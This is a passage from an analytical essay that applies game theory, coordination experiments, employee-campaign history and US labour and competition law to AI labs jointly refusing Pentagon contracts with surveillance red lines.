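Labs may also be unsure of the payoffs, since nobody knows exactly how many employees or customers would leave a lab that broke its line. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies games in which each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. It finds that this small uncertainty can eliminate one of the two equilibria, leaving the one where both players make the safer choice, which is the one that pays more if the rival is equally likely to do either. In the assurance example, signing averages 3.5 and refusing averages 3, so signing is safer.

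To see how the other equilibrium disappears, let x be the amount a lone signer loses, so that T is 8 − x. A lab signs if it estimates x at less than 2, because signing alone would still yield more than joint refusal. If a lab's estimate is just above 2, its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is at least an even chance that the rival will sign. At even odds, refusing yields 3 on average and signing yields 5.5 − x/2, or about 4.5, so this lab signs too. Labs with slightly higher estimates can expect this, so they also sign, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates until the two averages are equal, at x = 5.

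If the true loss is 4, both labs therefore sign, even though each is almost certain that both would prefer joint refusal. A loss above 2 makes refusal possible when the payoffs are common knowledge, but refusal is the safer choice only if the loss is above 5. Even then, both labs might sign, because a lab that is sure its rival will sign won't refuse, whatever the value of x.

The threshold is higher still with four labs. A lab can't tell how its estimate ranks among the four, so it puts the chance that all three rivals have higher estimates at only one in four. The break-even loss rises to 11, which is more than the 8 a lone signer gains.

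This problem arises because each lab relies on a private estimate. A declaration can reduce it by giving every lab the same evidence about the penalty, such as a list of senior researchers who say they will resign if their employer signs. If that evidence is much better than what each lab knows privately, joint refusal can become an equilibrium again at losses below the break-even point.

### Experiments with private and public information

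*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from other knowledge. Its four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played a butcher or a baker. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit only if the butcher made hot dogs.

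The experimenters varied how players learned that working together would pay more that day. Some heard it from a messenger and knew nothing about what their partner had heard. Others also learned that their partner knew, and some of these learned that their partner knew that they knew. The last group heard it over a loudspeaker. The lead author, Kyle Thomas, told the Harvard Gazette (*Understanding common knowledge*, 2015) that about 15% of players tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives similar figures: about 10%, just under half and about 90%.

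A lab with a critical belief of 0.6 could rely on a partner who cooperates 85% of the time, but not on one who cooperates half the time. A lab that needed 90% would still not sign. The comparison is limited because the players were risking small sums. They also had no reason to betray a partner who cooperated, so the results provide little evidence about labs in a prisoner's dilemma.

Later work found the same effect in groups. *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) used a game in which a group receives a shared benefit only if its members contribute enough in total, which is closer to the position of four labs whose red line fails if one capable lab signs. People contributed more when the required total was common knowledge, because they were more certain that others would contribute. *Children Use Common Knowledge to Solve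 Coordination Problems* (Deutchman and McAuliffe, 2023) tested 133 children aged six to nine with stories about a two-player problem. Deutchman's dissertation reports that children can use common knowledge this way by age six.

### The objection that nobody reasons through endless levels

The evidence partly supports the objection that all this is too abstract to matter because nobody thinks "I know that she knows that I know" more than a few times over. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020), 802 people played a game in which two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet for coffee in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00. They lose a lot of money if one goes to the canteen and the other to the office.

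Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't safely go to the canteen, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 can't safely go either, because the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and go to the office. The same reasoning applies to every earlier time, as it does to each of Rubinstein's confirmations, so the only safe plan is for both always to go to the office.

Hardly anyone followed that plan. People who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen about 90% of the time, and 89% of participants said that for someone arriving at 8:10, it was common knowledge that both players had arrived before 9:00. Pairs met in the canteen more than 80% of the time when both players came before 8:50, but nearly half failed to coordinate when one came at 8:50. The online players kept an average of $2.36 from a $10 bonus, although always going to the office would have guaranteed them $9.80.

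Real executives would therefore probably treat two or three private assurances as enough and not sign, whereas Rubinstein's model predicts that they would sign even after 99 confirmations. This could work well while both labs feel sure of each other, but fail when one has reason to doubt the other, such as a new deadline or a report that a third lab has signed. Expertise may not help much, since students on a course about AI and multi-agent systems did only slightly better than the online players.

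The objection is weaker against public statements, because people can recognise a public event without working through the levels. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) argues that people combine a limited ability to track who knows what with an intuitive sense that an event is "out there". Participants read stories about two neighbours who witness a car crash together, or who learn separately that the other knows about it. When the neighbours saw the crash together, participants were on average 76% certain that a character held a belief with two levels of "she knows that I know", and 73% certain with six.

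De Freitas and colleagues then asked about a sentence with 18 levels, which nobody could follow. In a second study, which used cartoons of two security guards who see a coffee spill, 89.5% of participants agreed that the 18-level belief was justified when the guards saw the spill together. Only 17.5% agreed when neither guard could see the other, and they made the same kind of mistake as the players in the canteen. Both studies had only about 60 participants each and measured what people thought fictional characters believed. But together with the butcher and baker experiments, they suggest that publicity affects people who have never thought about infinite levels.

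### Choices for whoever drafts the declaration

For this purpose, a channel is public if its readers can tell who else is reading. Chwe argued this in *Rational Ritual* (2001), which explains public ceremonies as ways of creating common knowledge. People at a coronation see both the new monarch and the crowd watching. Chwe applied the same idea to advertising. If people want a product only if others buy it, it helps to advertise during the Super Bowl, the American football final, because every viewer knows that millions of others are watching. Separate small advertisements could reach the same number of people, but those people would not know about each other.

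The most important audience for a declaration about red lines is the few people at each lab who can approve or reject the contract. A social media post is a poor way to reach them because nobody can tell whose feed it appeared in. Drafters can address the text to those people by name, give it to news outlets that all the labs follow, and ask for a public acknowledgement. The employees' letter of February 2026 did some of this by addressing the leaders of both companies, and enough outlets reported it that neither leadership could plausibly claim not to have seen it.

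**One text is usually better than several.** Suppose there are four labs, and each has an independent 95% chance of reading any given statement by someone else. If an outside group publishes one joint text, a lab that has read it can be 86% sure that its three rivals have too. If each lab publishes its own statement, each rival has three statements to read, and the chance that all three rivals read all three is 63%. If the chance of each reading were 94%, that would fall to 57%, below the critical belief. With separate texts, the labs also have to work out whether different wordings commit them to the same thing.

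A lab's wording also affects whether its position becomes common knowledge. Pinker, who co-wrote the butcher and baker study, argues in his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* that blunt statements create common knowledge and euphemisms do not. In an experiment he ran with James Lee, which the Association for Psychological Science describes, people read about a man inviting a colleague to his flat. Readers became less certain with each added level of who knew what when he only hinted at sex, but remained certain at every level when he asked her outright. "We will not sign a contract that permits mass domestic surveillance" is similarly direct. If a lab says only that it "takes surveillance concerns seriously", its rivals may guess what it means but can't be sure the others have made the same guess.

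**If labs publish their statements simultaneously, none has to go first.** When they publish one after another, the first is exposed until the second follows, and the buyer can use the delay to make the second a better offer. This risk is small if the first statement is firm and the labs are in an assurance game, because the second lab then does better to refuse too. For a simultaneous release, the labs have to agree on a time in private and trust each other to publish, though everyone will notice if one doesn't. When labs do publish in sequence, each later statement can mention the earlier ones. Everyone can see whether these acknowledgements have appeared, so they don't leave the sender unsure whether the last message arrived, as Rubinstein's confirmations do.

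Names are easier to verify than anonymous signatures. Google's leaders could treat the anonymous signatures on the February letter as common knowledge only if they trusted the organisers' checks and believed that OpenAI's leaders trusted those checks too. But some people probably signed only because they could stay anonymous, so banning anonymity could shrink the list. A drafter can instead publish the verification method, have an organisation that all the labs trust do the checks, and report named and anonymous signers separately.

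**Counts should be separate for each lab.** If the February letter had given only a combined total, every signer could have worked at Google. Google's leaders could see from the separate figures how many people at OpenAI had signed. A running count has a small disadvantage, because two executives who look on different days see different numbers. A dated total, published at a fixed time each day, would give them the same number.

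Publicity can also spread discouraging news. When Axios published a Pentagon official's prediction that Google and OpenAI would give in, the leaders of every lab could read it and assume that their rivals had read it too. In an assurance game, such a prediction can help cause the labs to give in together. A declaration with very few signers from one lab could have the same effect by showing every rival how little support the red line had there. Organisers can avoid this by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only once each lab's count is large enough to reassure the others.

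## When a costless promise is believed

A public declaration can make it common knowledge that a lab said it would refuse a contract, but not that it will refuse. Rival labs still have to decide whether to believe the promise. For example, while OpenAI was negotiating its own contract with the Pentagon in February 2026, it said it shared Anthropic's red lines.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty for making it or going back on it. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company that has two jobs to fill, one demanding and one easy, and an applicant who would be unhappy in the wrong one. The company can learn how able she is by asking her, because she has no reason to lie. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, the company learns nothing from her answer.

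In theory, everyone could also ignore all talk. If nobody listens, speakers may as well talk nonsense, and then nobody has a reason to listen. Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language don't behave like this. Listeners start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### Two tests for a promise

Farrell and Rabin use two tests to judge whether a promise is credible. A promise is **self-committing** if the speaker wants to keep it once the listener believes it. It is **self-signalling** if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when the speaker means to keep it. "I'm going to the Italian restaurant", said to a friend who wants to eat with you, passes both tests. You will want to go there if your friend believes you, and you would not want your friend to believe it if you were going somewhere else.

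Suppose both labs in the two-lab example already have a public red line, so a lone signer loses 4 whatever it says next. Lab A now adds, "We will refuse this contract." If B believes this and refuses, A gets 6 by refusing and 4 by signing. A therefore wants to keep its promise, which makes the promise self-committing. But if A has already decided to sign, it gets 4 if B refuses and only 3 if B signs. A still wants B to believe the promise in that case, so the promise is not self-signalling.

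| Loss to a lone signer | Payoff from signing alone | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | No | No |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The promise becomes self-committing when the loss exceeds 2 and self-signalling when it exceeds 5. Above 5, a lab that plans to sign wants its rival to sign too, to avoid standing out, so it has no reason to pretend it will refuse.

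Robert Aumann, who formally defined common knowledge, argued in 1990 that a promise like the one in the middle row "conveys no information about what the players will do", because a lab would make it whether it meant to refuse or to sign. If B put the probability that A would refuse at 0.5 before the promise, it should still do so afterwards. That is below the critical belief of 0.6, so B signs.

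Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would help a good deal in practice. Farrell had already suggested in 1988 that whether the argument holds depends on when the speaker decides what to do. If A's board has secretly decided to sign before it makes the statement, Aumann's argument is compelling. If A makes the statement first and decides later, it may expect B to believe the statement, and then A's best choice is to refuse. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a lab in the middle of contract talks has already decided.

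### Experiments with and without a reason to lie

Economists have tested these arguments by paying students to play stag hunts. In these games, cooperating corresponds to refusing the contract, and playing safe corresponds to signing it.

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues used a game in which both players earned 1,000 points if both cooperated. A player who cooperated alone earned nothing, and one who played safe earned 800 whatever the other did. Nobody who planned to play safe could gain by lying, so Aumann's objection did not apply. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players cooperated 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one of them could send a message and 90% when both could. When only one player sends a message, it reassures the listener, but the sender still has to guess how the listener will respond.

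*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared this game with one that gave players a reason to lie. The 160 participants at the University of Manchester played ten rounds on computers, with a different opponent each round. In the new game, each player earned 700 if both played safe, but a player who played safe against a cooperator earned 900. Where the researchers allowed messages, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose ___" before choosing.

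In both games, players promised cooperation more than 80% of the time, but they kept their promises much less often in the second, which rewarded lying. When both players promised to cooperate, both did in 137 of 148 cases (93%) in the first game, copied from Cooper and colleagues, but in only 32 of 130 (25%) in the second. Messages also raised the share of the second game's rounds in which only one player cooperated, from 27% to 47%. If labs behaved like this, a round of declarations would produce more lone refusers.

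Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found much more cooperation, although the incentives to lie were similar. His 252 participants, mostly students at a university in Barcelona, also played for ten rounds, but only one player in each pair sent a message, marked by hand on a slip of paper. Both players cooperated 86% of the time with messages and 16% without. Of the senders who promised to cooperate, 94% kept their promise.

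Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. In one version, senders chose their action before writing the message, and everyone knew this. Joint cooperation fell to 38%, and senders kept only 57% of their promises to cooperate. A lab with a critical belief of 0.6 would refuse if its rival were 94% likely to keep its word, but not if its rival were only 57% likely to do so.

| Study | Who sent messages | Could lying pay? | Both cooperated without messages | Both cooperated with messages |
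|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both players | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both players | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both players | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | One player, before choosing | Yes | 16% | 86% |
| Charness | One player, after choosing | Yes | 13% | 38% |

The payoffs do not explain why talk worked so much better in Barcelona than in Manchester. Charness reran his experiment with Clark and colleagues' payoffs, and both players still cooperated 84% of the time. He suggested three other explanations: two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, people may trust handwriting more than a computer message, and students in the two cities may have expected different things of their fellow players.

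Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* reports some evidence for the first explanation. In a 2005 study of another stag hunt, both players cooperated 52% of the time when one sent a message and 34% when both did. But this 18-percentage-point difference is much smaller than the gap between Barcelona and Manchester, so the number of messages is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

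Expectations probably mattered too, because they can be self-fulfilling. It made sense to distrust promises in Manchester, where players who had exchanged them cooperated only half the time, and to trust them in Barcelona, where nearly everyone kept theirs. Expectations can also differ widely between groups playing under identical rules. Among the groups in which senders chose before writing, players in one group of six cooperated in all 60 of the choices they made after a promise to cooperate, while players in another cooperated in 3 of 46. A lab's record of keeping earlier promises may therefore affect its credibility more than the exact payoffs do.

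Ellingsen and Östling explain how talk can work despite Aumann's objection. They assume that people think only a few steps ahead and slightly prefer to tell the truth when lying gains them nothing. The least sophisticated player acts at random and has no reason to lie about it. A player one step ahead expects this, so it believes the messages it receives. A player two steps ahead expects its listener to believe it, so it promises to cooperate and then does. In the two-lab example, this player says "We will refuse" and refuses, because 6 is better than 4. Without the slight preference for honesty, messages would have no effect in their model.

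The wording of the message also matters. Dugar and Shahriar (2018), in *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, found that bare statements of intention did not improve results in their stag hunts. When players could write anything, most gave a reason for choosing the better outcome. In network experiments by Charness, Feri and colleagues, fixed messages worked quite well in a stag hunt but had little effect in a harder game, where free chat was very effective. A lab should therefore state what it intends to do and explain why joint refusal is better for every lab.

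### Talk in a prisoner's dilemma

If breaking a public line carries no penalty, the payoff from signing alone is 8. A's promise "We will refuse" is then neither self-committing nor self-signalling, because A would rather sign even if B believed the promise and refused. Farrell and Rabin conclude that players can't escape a prisoner's dilemma by talking.

Charness' results in a prisoner's dilemma fit this conclusion. Each player earned 90 if both cooperated and 70 if neither did, but a lone defector earned 120 and left the other with 10. Senders promised to cooperate in 79% of rounds but kept only 7 of their 71 promises. Listeners cooperated after only 6 of the 71.

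By contrast, David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of experiments from 1958 to 1992 found that discussion raised cooperation in social dilemmas by roughly 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis also found a large average effect of about one standard deviation, with 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. Charness allowed only a single fixed sentence between anonymous strangers, which is much more limited than a conversation.

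One explanation is that these players were not in a prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Rabin note that when the stakes are moderate, people often behave as if they want to cooperate provided the other person does. Defection earns more money, but guilt or a sense of fairness can make it feel worse. Suppose A's executives would feel bad enough about breaking a promise that their payoff from signing alone fell from 8 to 5. They would then prefer joint refusal, and the labs would be in an assurance game.

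Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) suggests that this sense of obligation is personal. After players had exchanged messages, he gave some of them new partners, and some of these new partners had received a promise from someone else. Players were more likely to keep their own promises than to honour another person's. A lab's new chief executive, or a board that never approved the lab's statement, may likewise feel less bound by it than the person who made it.

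### From students to boards of directors

Participants in Barcelona earned about $10 each, and those in Manchester about £8. Guilt can outweigh a few dollars, but it may matter little against a contract that could lead to years of classified work. Directors also answer to investors and can share the blame with colleagues. The large effects in prisoner's dilemmas are therefore a poor guide to what a board would do if signing the contract were clearly more profitable.

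Results from stag hunts may apply better to AI labs, since a lab in an assurance game wants to keep its promise if others believe it. Unlike the students in the experiments, labs also know each other's identity, expect to meet again and have reputations to protect. Charness observes that these factors could make coordination easier outside experiments.

Price-fixing suggests that companies respond to cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin describe one firm telling another, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Both firms want to keep the agreement if each will return to full production when the other cheats and both care enough about future profits. But a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cut output, so the offer is not self-signalling. Competition law nevertheless discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence supports this caution.

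The comparison is too favorable to labs, though. A firm can punish a cheating rival within months by increasing production, but a lab that has just lost a large government contract to a rival may have no equally quick way to retaliate.

### When a few labs would sign whatever happened

A promise is harder to trust if the lab making it might sign even if every other lab refused. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies this uncertainty between two countries deciding whether to buy new weapons. Most countries would rather that neither armed, but each knows only its own cost of arming. A country whose cost is very low will arm whatever the other does.

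Even a slight chance of meeting such a country can make everyone arm. Suppose each country's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A country loses 1.5 if the other arms and it doesn't, and gains 0.0026 from being the only one to arm. The 0.26% of countries with a cost below 0.0026 will arm whatever the other does. Countries with slightly higher costs will also arm, because the small risk of losing 1.5 outweighs their cost. This raises the share that arms to about 0.7%. The risk of not arming is now greater, so the share rises to 1.2%, then 2.1%, and so on until every country arms.

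Baliga and Sjöström prove that costless messages can stop this. Before deciding, each country says either "dove" or "hawk". With the numbers above, their solution divides countries into three groups.

| Country | Share | Message | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough: lowest cost of arming | 6% | Dove | Always arms |
| Fairly tough | 4% | Hawk | Arms unless the other also says "hawk" |
| Normal: highest cost of arming | 90% | Dove | Arms unless the other also says "dove" |

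Both countries now refrain from arming about 81% of the time, whereas without messages they always arm. No country gains by changing its message. A very tough country says "dove" because it wants its opponent to stay unarmed. A normal country says "dove" because saying "hawk" would get it into more arms races. A fairly tough country says "hawk" because it cares most about matching its opponent's choice, and this message lets it do so every time.

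Hearing "dove" is reassuring even though very tough countries say it too. Without messages, fear spreads from very tough countries to fairly tough ones and then to normal ones. Once the fairly tough countries have identified themselves as hawks, fear can no longer spread through them to normal countries. A normal country that hears "dove" faces about a 6% chance that its opponent is very tough, for an expected loss of just under 0.10, which is less than the cost of arming.

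The same reasoning suggests that "We will refuse" can reassure rival labs even though a lab that is certain to sign would also say it. But this works only if such labs are rare, and xAI may have been one. Mixed messages can also do harm in the model, where both countries arm if one says "hawk" and the other says "dove".

Baliga and Sjöström give an example of a false dove. In 1935, Hitler signed a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but he had no intention of respecting it.

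### Signs that a lab means what it says

**The lab gives something up by making the statement.** In the assurance version of the example, suppose both labs will sign unless A's promise persuades B to refuse. If A secretly plans to sign, a successful lie raises its payoff from 3 to 4. If A means to refuse, being believed raises its payoff from 3 to 6. A sacrifice worth 2 when A makes the statement, such as turning down a smaller contract it would otherwise have accepted, would therefore make lying unprofitable but still leave an honest lab better off.

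Slantchev (2004) distinguishes two ways an action can make an intention believable. The actor can sink a cost, which it has to pay whatever happens next, or tie its own hands by changing what it will want to do later. Mobilising an army does both, because it is expensive and improves the chances of winning a war. A lab sinks a cost when it turns down a contract. It can tie its hands by making its statement so prominent that customers and staff would leave if it broke its word.

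**The statement exposes the lab to retaliation.** Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a state may build up arms, change alliances or strike first if it comes to see another as hostile. Sounding hostile is therefore risky, so even costless statements between adversaries can be informative. A lab that tells the Pentagon it will refuse likewise gives officials a reason to punish it or look for another supplier. Amodei published his refusal in February 2026, with a deadline a day away and Anthropic facing two threats. The refusal was informative because a lab that planned to sign would have had little reason to take that risk.

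**The lab has not already made its decision.** Charness' results suggest that a promise is less reliable if the speaker chose what to do before making it. Rivals can ask whether the board has voted, whether a draft contract exists and whether the lab would pause negotiations while the declaration is in force. Evasive answers are a reason for caution, but silence alone is weaker evidence. Farrell and Rabin use a hiring example to show that people sometimes withhold information because revealing it would weaken their bargaining position. A lab that intends to refuse may stay silent for the same reason if it still hopes to win better terms.

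## Choosing who speaks: employees or companies

A lab's employees and its leaders can both declare a red line, but their declarations change different parts of the game. Employees don't decide which contracts the company signs, so Lab B can't treat a letter from Lab A's staff as a promise that A will refuse. But B can learn from the letter how much signing might hurt A. If enough researchers might resign or refuse to work on the project, A's payoff from signing alone (T) could fall from 8 to 4, as in the assurance version of the two-lab example.

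A's board can turn down the contract, so B can learn more about what A will do from the board's statement than from one by employees. The board's statement also lowers T if customers would leave a company that broke its word. But a board can reverse its decision, and competition law limits what it may arrange with B.

When employees say they will leave only if their company alone signs the contract, the threat no longer applies once a rival has signed. Employees therefore have to decide whether they would leave regardless of what rivals did. The employees who signed the February 2026 letter did not threaten to leave, and their leaders had to guess what would happen if the company signed the contract.

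### How one missing signer can stop a letter

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why two groups with almost the same opinions can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a crowd of 100 people deciding whether to riot, but the model also applies to employees deciding whether to sign a letter.

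Suppose Lab A has ten key researchers, and each one who signs a letter adds 0.4 to what A would lose by signing the contract alone. One researcher is willing to sign the letter first, another will sign once it has one name, another once it has two, and so on up to nine. Each signature prompts the next, and all ten sign. Now suppose the researcher who needed one name needs two instead. The first researcher signs, but nobody else will sign a letter with only one name, so it ends up with one signature.

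| Thresholds of the ten researchers | Signatures | A's payoff from signing alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 | 4 | Assurance game |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 7.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |

A rival that saw only the second letter would wrongly conclude that A's researchers hardly cared about the contract, and so would A's own managers. An organiser can therefore achieve more by finding one more person willing to sign early than by persuading several people with high thresholds.

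The economist Timur Kuran added that people often hide what they think. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he used this to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part. Many citizens opposed their governments but pretended otherwise, so nobody knew how many others would join a protest. A small event could then bring out much of this hidden opposition.

Signatures on the February letter more than tripled in two days. That fits a cascade of this kind, but heavy news coverage could also explain it, since many employees may not have heard of the letter on the first day.

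Allowing anonymous signatures can help a letter that has stopped gaining support. Suppose one of the researchers in the second group who needed to see two names was mainly afraid of managers, and would sign anonymously after seeing one name. The letter would then have two signatures, enough for the next researcher to sign, and eventually all ten would. But colleagues may give less weight to an anonymous signature. If they count it as half, the total is only 1.5, too low for the next researcher to sign.

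A rival also learns less about T from anonymous signatures. Someone who won't risk a manager's displeasure may be unlikely to resign, and the rival can't see whether the signer leads a critical project or joined last month. Ten named people who build the model may be better evidence about T than a hundred anonymous signers. Anonymous signatures are more useful for showing other employees that they are not alone.

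### Three employee campaigns

Technology workers had used public letters and pledges several times before 2026, with mixed results.

| Campaign | Signers | Main demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never Again" pledge, December 2016 | More than 2,800, from many companies | No databases for targeting people by race, religion or national origin | Several large companies said they would refuse, but no contract was on offer |
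| Google's Project Maven, April 2018 | More than 3,000, about 4% of the parent company's staff | Cancel the contract and ban "warfare technology" | Google let the contract lapse and adopted narrower limits; rivals took over the work |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 | Reinstate Sam Altman and replace the board | Altman returned within five days |

**The "Never Again" pledge.** After Donald Trump's election in 2016 revived talk of a registry of Muslims in the United States, The Intercept asked nine technology companies whether they would help build one, and only Twitter said no. Shortly afterwards, technology workers pledged not to help, and to resign rather than comply if their employers forced them to. Within days of the pledge, Facebook, Google, Apple and Microsoft had each told reporters that they would not take part.

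The timing suggests that the pledge helped, although the reporters' questions also put pressure on the companies. Each company answered for itself, so none needed an agreement with its rivals. Google pointed out that nobody had asked it to build a registry, so the companies also lost no revenue and angered no customer by refusing.

Under Project Maven, Google was supplying the Pentagon with AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees asked the company to cancel the work and promise never to "build warfare technology", according to *Tech workers revolt* (Eaves, 2018). Hundreds of academics supported them in a letter that also asked Google to back a ban on autonomous weapons. *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* (Future of Life Institute, 2018) reports that a small group of employees resigned that May.

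In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. About a dozen people reportedly resigned, roughly one for every 250 signers, so Google was probably not reacting only to the number of departures. It may also have feared more resignations, trouble recruiting and months of bad publicity.

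The letter restrained only Google. According to Nolan, Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. Organisers at the Tech Workers Coalition had seen this problem and started a petition asking Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon to stay out of defence contracts. Eaves found 199 signatures on it at the end of April, compared with more than 3,000 on the letter to Google. Amazon and Microsoft therefore had little reason to think they would lose staff by taking the contract.

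On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Three days later, most of the staff signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. By the night of 21 November he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The threat was strong because almost everyone made it and leaving looked easy, since Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who wanted one. Many employees also stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed, because a sale of their shares was pending, so the demand served their financial interests. Employees who oppose a profitable contract are usually acting against theirs.

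The letter may still have exaggerated what staff wanted. Business Insider reported the next month that few of them wanted to work at Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. By Kuran's argument, support can also be overstated, because a person who disagrees may sign to avoid standing out once nearly every colleague has signed. The board gave in without finding out how many would have left.

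Where employees would go also affects rivals' payoffs. If researchers leave a lab that signs and join one that refuses, they lower T for the first lab and raise S, the payoff from refusing alone, for the second.

### Why staff had less leverage at Google by 2026

About a thousand Google employees signed a letter in spring 2026 opposing its classified contract with the Pentagon, but Google kept the contract. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former staff why the tactic that worked in 2018 had stopped working.

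One explanation, from a former employee who had resigned over Maven, was that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. This is more convincing for ordinary software engineers than for the people who build the most capable models, because labs were still competing fiercely for the latter. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A few dozen such researchers may have kept their leverage.

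Google had also made organising harder. The same former employee said that after Maven the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Google's models, told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter and many did not know about the contract. In Granovetter's model, employees who can't see each other's signatures can't respond to them. Punishment may also have raised employees' thresholds. In April 2024, Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and soon dismissed more.

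Rivals' actions probably mattered most. In 2018, Google could drop Maven without the government punishing it. By the time it signed in 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing them. Google's choice had been between joint refusal (6 in the example) and signing alone (8, or less if staff rebelled). Now it was between signing with the others (3) and refusing alone (0), so a staff threat to rebel only if Google signed alone no longer affected the decision.

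This suggests that employees have the most influence before the first rival signs. The February letter came early enough to influence Google and OpenAI, although xAI had reportedly already accepted. Nolan reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over its deal. One known departure isn't enough to show how many employees OpenAI lost by signing, but it gave other labs no reason to expect a mass exit.

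### What labour law protects

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't stop a private company from dismissing someone for signing a letter. The main federal protection is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Section 7 gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer that dismisses people for protected activity may have to reinstate them and pay their lost wages.

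Two limits matter for a letter about red lines.

- **Who signs.** The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managers who make company policy. The senior people whose names would impress a rival most are therefore the least likely to have protection.
- **What they ask for.** In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who handed out leaflets about the minimum wage and a state labour law, because employees can try to improve their position through politics. But the Court said that some causes have too little connection with people's interests as employees. It had earlier upheld the dismissal of television technicians who attacked the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their dispute over working conditions.

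A letter that says only "our company should not help the government to spy on citizens" could fall outside the act. Signers have a better argument for protection if they also ask for something about their own jobs, such as the right to decline military projects or to know what their work will be used for. The request has to be genuine, and even then it doesn't guarantee protection. The act also doesn't let employees publish confidential contract terms.

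State law may fill part of the gap. California, where Google and OpenAI have their headquarters, forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and its courts have read this to include support for a cause. The rule applies to managers as well. It is less clear whether the rule covers someone who publicly opposes the employer's business decision.

Employees of rival labs have more freedom to act together than their employers do. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, human labour is not an article of commerce, and ordinary labour organising is exempt from competition law. The exemption is clearest for disputes about pay and conditions. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court refused to protect a union that had joined with companies to keep out their competitors. If executives at two labs used a joint staff letter to pass promises to each other, they could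 lose the legal advantage of having employees speak.

### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab acting alone does not violate it. A company may generally choose its customers and announce its terms in advance. But if two labs agree to refuse the same customer's terms, they have given up competing on those terms, and a court will ask whether the agreement is legal.

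Courts judge agreements in two main ways. They treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal without hearing any justification. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their harms and benefits to competition. Courts could apply either approach to a joint red line, and three Supreme Court cases suggest that it would be hard to defend.

The case with the closest facts is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly defended poor people at the city's expense. In 1983 they jointly refused new cases to get higher fees, and the city gave in within about two weeks. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean better representation for their clients. The Court held that their joint refusal was price-fixing, and therefore illegal even if the old fees were too low and the cause was good.

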